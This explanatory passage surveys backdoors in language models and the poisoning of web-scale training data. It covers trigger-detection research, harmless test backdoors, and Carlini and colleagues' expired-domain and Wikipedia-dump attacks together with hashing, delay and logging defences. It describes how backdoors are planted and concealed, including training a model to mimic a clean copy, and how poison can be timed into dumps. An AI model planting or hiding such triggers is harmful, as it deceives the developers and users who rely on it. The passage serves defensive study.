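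Another method gives an auditor clues but not a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to a public Llama 2 with the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor, one of the models that Microsoft had tested. The method's top-ranked prompts included "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. In a model whose jailbreak trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method found a group of prompts about playing an archaic character. An auditor could start guessing from such themes.

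### Telling a backdoor from an ordinary jailbreak

Knowing which behaviour to look for makes the search easier but also produces false leads. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into about 800 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, in most cases poisoning 10% of the examples. They assumed the defender has the model's weights and knows the behaviour of concern, but has no training data or clean model.

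The simplest method the researchers tried was to test tokens one by one. They put the real trigger among about 24,000 random tokens, added each token to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. The method required about 3.6 million answers per model, and it worked only because the trigger was on the list. Testing all pairs of those tokens would mean 576 million candidates.

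Three methods that use gradients to improve a string step by step never found the trigger. Instead, they found strings that jailbreak the model without using the backdoor. The single-token tests had the same problem. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the typical random token produced harmful answers to 53% of the requests. In another model, 344 random tokens ranked above the real trigger.

Hughes and colleagues therefore propose a further check on strings that produce the bad behaviour. They calculate a quantity σ₁, which describes how strongly a change in the prompt alters the parameters' influence on, for example, the model's tendency to refuse, and then

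ρ = σ₁ with the string / σ₁ without it.

Most planted triggers brought ρ below 0.8, while most ordinary jailbreak strings did not. But the researchers set the limit at 0.7 when describing the method, and the values for planted triggers in their chart are averages over several attacks. The check looks promising, but it needs to be tested on new models with a limit fixed in advance.

An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can also try to hide the backdoor by training the model to behave like a clean copy on ordinary prompts. In the tests, this cut the average success rate of backdoors meant to stop the model from refusing requests from 39% to 9%. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding runs that damaged the whole model. An attacker who can only poison data could not use this technique.

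Triggers that are ideas with no fixed wording are harder to find by listing tokens. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internal activity to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the situation that sets it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Harmless backdoors as test cases

Researchers need backdoored models to test methods for finding triggers, but publishing a dangerous one is risky, so some plant harmless behaviours instead. The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by an entrant called zxsimon, reports that the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU hours for the training and that trying random prompts did not work.

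The competition, Microsoft's scanner and *ToxScreen* all dealt with backdoors from fine-tuning or RLHF. Poison from web pages enters earlier, during pre-training, and two groups have released models that could serve as test cases for it:

- The makers of *Gaperon* (2025), a set of English and French models, planted triggers of three Latin words that make the model switch from English to French or German. Each poisoned example appeared only once among trillions of tokens, yet the triggers worked with high accuracy.
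- *Apertus* (2025), which describes open models from ETH Zurich and partner institutions in Switzerland, reports adding 50 harmless poisoned conversations to the pre-training data, each of them twice. The developers published the conversations so that others can check whether the behaviour survives post-training.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, examined how a language-switching backdoor like *Gaperon*'s works inside models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. A fixed trigger makes these models switch from English to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Suppressing certain features stopped the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger. The features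 that detect a trigger were not always the ones that control the response.

The Inria researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, which a defender can't do. Nobody seems to have published a test of finding an unknown trigger in a model poisoned during pre-training. Microsoft's scanner might do worse on such a model, because it relies on the model reproducing poisoned examples that made up half of a small fine-tuning set. Poison from the web would be far more diluted, and each of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents contained different gibberish. But they all shared the same trigger, so the model might still reproduce it.

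## How dataset curators and others responded

Nobody can reliably find an unknown trigger in a finished model, so it is safer to keep altered data out of training. Carlini and colleagues proposed one defence for image lists and two for Wikipedia's dumps. They described the attacks and defences to the maintainers of all ten image datasets and to researchers at Wikimedia.

### Fingerprints for listed images

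The simplest protection against swapped pictures is to distribute the pictures themselves, but storage costs, privacy and copyright rule this out for most maintainers. What they can distribute is a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. The maintainer computes

h_i = SHA-256(x_i)

for each picture x_i and publishes h_i in the index next to the address and caption. A client who later receives the file x_i′ from the same address keeps it only if SHA-256(x_i′) = h_i. Nobody knows how to construct a different file with a given SHA-256 hash, so an attacker who buys the domain can serve any picture they like, but the client will throw it away.

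The check works only if the hash was computed before the attack. It also assumes that the maintainer honestly sends everyone the same index and that the download software compares the hashes. Carlini and colleagues accepted these assumptions because clients already trusted maintainers and software in this way, which made hashes the quickest defence to introduce.

Two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but these offered little protection. Neither dataset came with official download software, so people used scripts written by others. The researchers examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate program.

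After the disclosure, the makers of six more datasets published SHA-256 hashes. The table includes three collections of web documents with pictures (MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC) that came out after the first version of the paper.

| Dataset | Released | Fingerprints of the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig, FaceScrub | 2010, 2014 | cryptographic hashes, already there before the disclosure |
| CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B | 2018–2022 | SHA-256 hashes, added after the disclosure |
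| COYO-700M | 2022 | perceptual hashes only |
| VGG Face | 2015 | none |
| MMC4, RefinedWeb, OBELISC | 2023 | none |

The three newer datasets had the same weakness as the older ones. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought domains hosting at least 0.01% of the pictures in MMC4 and OBELISC and 0.02% of those in RefinedWeb, or about 35,000 to 55,000 pictures in each.

It is unclear which version of the pictures some of the new hashes describe. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the organisation discarded all the photos after computing their embeddings. Carlini and colleagues note that the only hashes LAION-5B's makers had released earlier covered the text of the address and caption. The new hashes therefore probably come from a later download, at least for LAION-400M. If so, a matching hash shows that a client has the picture that was online at the time of that download. A picture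 swapped before then would pass the check, although the researchers found no sign of a swap when they searched LAION-400M in 2022.

### What checking costs

Exact hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. A website may recompress its images, crop them, or replace them with sharper versions, and each change produces a different hash.

Carlini and colleagues measured how requiring matching hashes would affect CC-3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of these matched their original hash. Anyone who downloaded the dataset and rejected mismatches would have lost the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online.

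Almost all of those 1.8 million pictures were probably harmless. In 2022, an attacker with $10,000 could have bought control of at least 0.11% of the dataset, or about 3,600 pictures. To be safe from that attacker, the client would discard up to 500 pictures for each one the attacker could have altered. The researchers didn't train models on the checked and unchecked versions, so it is not known how much worse a model trained on the checked version would be. But few people would give up most of a dataset to prevent an attack that nobody has observed.

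A perceptual hash summarises roughly what a picture looks like, so a resized or recompressed copy gets the same or nearly the same value. COYO-700M's makers released hashes of this kind. These hashes catch a careless attacker, but earlier research had shown that people can modify a picture to give it the same perceptual hash as an unrelated one. Carlini and colleagues therefore expect such hashes to offer no meaningful protection against their attacks.

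Checking perceptual hashes may make an attack more laborious. In the experiments on LAION-400M, the attacker put the same picture at 1,000 addresses. If the client checked perceptual hashes, the attacker would have to modify that picture in up to 1,000 ways, each to match a different original, and the modified copies would still have to teach the model the same false association. The researchers didn't test this, and they list looser checks of this kind for future work.

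The researchers' search for past attacks suggests another compromise, although they don't propose it as a defence. A client could discard changed pictures only from domains with a new registration since the dataset's release. Of CC-3M's domains with more than ten images, only three had both changed pictures and a new registration, so the client would lose very little. This would target the cheap attack that the researchers measured, but it wouldn't help against someone who breaks into a website whose owner has never changed. Looking up registration records for the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M would also be slow.

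Maintainers could also regularly delete addresses on expired domains from their lists. This would remove no usable data, because no one can download a picture from a domain that nobody owns. However, maintainers would have to delete the addresses before an attacker registers the domain, and this wouldn't protect clients who use an old copy of the list.

### A check that users must switch on

Most requests to the researchers' domains came from img2dataset, so Carlini and colleagues wrote an optional hash check for that tool. They also published their own copy of the hashes for datasets where they had the original files or something close to them.

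The hash check in *img2dataset* is still optional, according to the documentation for version 1.47.0 on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. By default, the tool calculates the SHA-256 hash of every picture it downloads and stores the hash with the caption, but doesn't compare it with anything. To reject altered pictures, the user has to name the dataset index column that contains the published hashes. The documentation recommends this to people who want to be "extra safe" and adds that some of the rejected pictures are still good.

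The tool calculates the hashes anyway, so computing time doesn't explain this default. It also stores the hash of each file as downloaded, so a user who becomes suspicious later can compare it with the published hash without downloading everything again. The saved pictures normally can't be checked this way, because the tool shrinks them to 256 by 256 pixels before saving them.

By default, img2dataset discards pictures if the website's owner has signalled that they don't want them used for AI. But its integrity check is off unless the user turns it on, so anyone who follows LAION's advice to use img2dataset and keeps the standard settings gets no protection against swapped pictures.

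The example command in the PyPI documentation uses MD5, an older hash function, instead of SHA-256. People can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. This weakness doesn't help someone who buys an expired domain, because they would have to match the hash of a picture they didn't make, which is still impractical. But someone who owned the website from the start could prepare a harmless and a malicious picture with the same hash, wait until the harmless one is in the dataset, and replace it with the malicious one. SHA-256 prevents both attacks.

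### The reviewers' objection

The committee that accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had a serious reservation. It wrote that an attack paper should either break existing defences or reveal a weakness that researchers had overlooked, and it thought this paper did neither because the attack works "only in situations where standard integrity protection measures are absent". The committee accepted the paper mainly because its concrete examples showed that poisoning was practical, and it also valued the measurements.

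Carlini and colleagues agreed with the quoted statement but replied that such protection was missing from "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". They compared their attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to a website's database through an input field. Programmers have long known how to prevent SQL injection completely, but it remains a threat because they often fail to do so.

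The reviewers had a point about novelty, since the paper cites earlier cases in which people bought expired domains to exploit trust in the previous owner, for example to take over email addresses or to serve malware through code that other websites still loaded. But nobody had shown that training datasets depended on the same trust in millions of domains, or what it would cost to abuse it. The hashes of PubFig and FaceScrub were mostly ignored, which also supports the researchers' argument, because a known defence only works if people use it.

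"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" makes a claim about every large dataset that was already too broad at the time. The paper mentions the three new datasets without hashes, but CommonPool had been released in April 2023 with a hash of each image.

The reply also contains the best explanation for slow adoption. LAION-400M's makers made the hashes optional because, according to the researchers, many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. That preference may be reasonable for a student's experiment, but it is harder to defend for a company's product, because the company benefits from the extra data while its customers bear part of the risk.

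### Two defences for Wikipedia's dumps

Hashes can't stop frontrunning, because the malicious text is already in the official copy when Wikimedia publishes it. Both defences that Carlini and colleagues suggest lengthen the time a bad edit has to survive, so moderators are more likely to catch it in time.

The first is to copy articles in random order. An attacker would still know when the dump starts but not when a worker will reach a particular article, and would have to keep the edit in place for the whole dump to be sure of success. If the dump takes 24 hours and moderators need 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, the share of articles protected is

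1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896,

or about 90%.

That leaves about 10% of articles exposed. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% without any defence, but the higher figure doesn't mean the defence helps the attacker. The two aren't comparable because the researchers resolved every uncertainty against the attacker only for the 6.5% estimate.

The researchers' curve of reversion times allows a fairer comparison. Suppose the attacker edits an article just as the dump starts, and a worker reaches it at a random moment in the next 24 hours. The chance of success is then

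(average lifetime of the edit, counting no more than 24 hours) / 24 hours.

On the curve, 10% of reverted edits last longer than a day and 22% last between an hour and a day. The first group contributes 2.4 hours to the average. The second contributes at least 0.22 hours, if all its edits disappear after an hour, and about 2.75 hours if their lifetimes are spread evenly up to a day. Shorter lifetimes are likely to be more common, so 2.75 hours is probably too high. With random order, the attacker's chance of success would be between about 11% and 22%. Against a predictable dump, an attacker who edits an hour ahead would succeed roughly 32% of the time, because that share of edits lasts at least an hour. Random order would reduce the attacker's success by a factor of between 1.5 and 3. The researchers acknowledge that it would help less against someone with many accounts who restores the text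 after each reversion.

The second defence is to copy the articles as before but delay publishing the copy. Suppose a vandal changes an article at 09:50, a worker copies it at 10:00, and a moderator reverts the change at 13:00. If Wikimedia held the copy for a day, it could apply the moderator's reversion before release. During the waiting period, it would accept changes only from trusted moderators, because an attacker could otherwise use that time to remove good text from the copy.

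According to the researchers, a one-day delay would raise the share of vandalism that is reverted from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much in place. But the 50% is the share that moderators revert within five minutes, and few attackers could time an edit that precisely. If an attacker edits an hour ahead, the delay would cut the share that survives from 32% to 10%, or to about a third as much. The delay is still the larger and more certain improvement of the two, and it doesn't depend on keeping the article order secret.

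Neither defence works equally well everywhere. Attackers could choose articles that few people read, or languages with few moderators, where bad edits last longer. Both defences also depend on somebody recognising the edit as bad. A delay of a day or even a month won't help if an attacker makes small changes over a long time and each one looks reasonable to a human reader.

### What Wikimedia changed

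Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The organisation has since rebuilt much of its export system, but its engineers say they did so to guarantee a reliable service and retire the old export of page text, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. Wikimedia's downloads page, which now directs people to the new export, does not mention a random order or a waiting period for reversions.

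The new system collects recent edits from a continuous stream of events instead of sending workers through the live articles one by one. A Wikimedia Phabricator ticket describes a later step that reconciles the collected data with the wikis. The edits end up in large internal tables, from which the software writes the export files. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes one of these tables, which holds the current text of every page. The engineers update it once a day and process about 25 terabytes each time.

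This makes the old method of predicting copying times useless for the new files, since an article's position in the queue no longer matters. But if the new export has a fixed cut-off, an attacker who knows it could time an edit to within minutes of it. Half of all reverted edits last at least five minutes, while only a third last an hour, so such an attacker might do better than before. Whether they would depends on how long edits take to reach the table and when the reconciliation happens.

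The old export of current articles is also still available, and an engineer wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that there was no plan to remove it. The original attack may therefore still work against anyone who trains on that file.

Wikimedia added SHA-256 hashes to the new export after an engineer argued on Wikimedia Phabricator for abandoning the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. Each wiki's export now includes a list of hashes, which a standard command can compare with the downloaded files. Other organisations host copies of Wikimedia's dumps, so a user can download the large files from one of them and check them against the list from Wikimedia itself. But the hashes are computed from the finished export, so they still match if it contains vandalism.

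In September 2025, people on Wikimedia Phabricator noticed that one version of the English Wikipedia dump had accidentally grown to 74.9 gigabytes, about three times its usual size. One of them guessed that 99% of users would not spot the problem. Malicious edits to a few hundred articles would be harder to spot, because they would hardly change the file's size.

Developers could get about the same protection as a one-day delay without waiting for Wikimedia to introduce one. One of the new exports contains every version of each page, so a developer could choose, for each article, the latest version that remained unchanged for at least a day. This would exclude 90% of the vandalism that moderators eventually revert, and an attacker couldn't get around it by learning the export schedule. However, the history files are much larger than a file with only the current text, and the rule might select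 a very old version of an article that people edit every few hours.

Wikimedia Enterprise gives paying customers another way to avoid the public schedule. It offers bulk copies that each customer refreshes when they choose, so an outsider wouldn't know when to edit. It also sells a live stream of every change. A developer who uses the stream receives vandalism immediately and the reversion later, and has to make sure the reversion replaces the vandalism.

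### Text collections and the rest of the web

Most large text datasets contain the text itself, so their users mainly need to know that the files have not been damaged or replaced since publication. In *File checksums*, a post on the hosting site Hugging Face, jwkirchenbauer asked the makers of Dolma for hashes like those available for the Pile, because it was hard to verify a download with so many files. A Hugging Face employee replied that each large file's name in storage was already its SHA-256 hash.

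Such hashes guard against changes made after publication, but not against text that was already malicious when the crawler collected it. If the files and the hashes come from the same server, someone who controls that server can replace both.

Carlini and colleagues have no comparable remedy for collections like Common Crawl. Later downloads from an image list can be compared with an original good version, and Wikipedia's moderators mark bad edits by reverting them. An arbitrary web page has no known good version and no moderators. Its legitimate owner may also rewrite it completely from one month to the next, so even a drastic change is little help in deciding whether to trust it.

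The researchers suggest that developers could look for agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. But new websites are cheap, so developers would also need a way to tell whether the sites are independent of each other. The rule would also exclude everything that appears in only one place. This would be a particular problem for text, where developers try to remove repeated passages and keep what is unique. The researchers leave the details to future work, since a suitable rule depends on how each developer processes the data.

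### Public logs

All of these defences still require trust in the people who publish the data. An attacker who breaks into a maintainer's computer and changes the index can replace the hashes along with the captions, and every check will succeed. The attacker could also send the altered index to a single company and the correct one to everybody else. The company could then detect the change only by comparing its copy with other users' copies.

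Carlini and colleagues recommend public logs for datasets, modelled on certificate transparency. In that system, organisations that certify websites' identities record every certificate in public logs, so that a website's owner can discover a certificate issued to an impostor. A dataset log would record each address, caption and hash that a maintainer publishes. Clients could confirm that their index matches the one in the log, and outsiders could check it for wrong captions and expired domains. The researchers also suggest a similar log for download software, so that nobody can secretly give one user a version that inserts malicious data.

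A log makes an attack on one chosen victim much harder to hide, but it doesn't show whether an entry is true. If a false caption was in the dataset from the beginning, everyone will see the same false caption in the log. People still have to check the entries, and with billions of pictures, they will never get to most of them. The paper presents these logs as a future direction and doesn't report that any maintainer has set one up.
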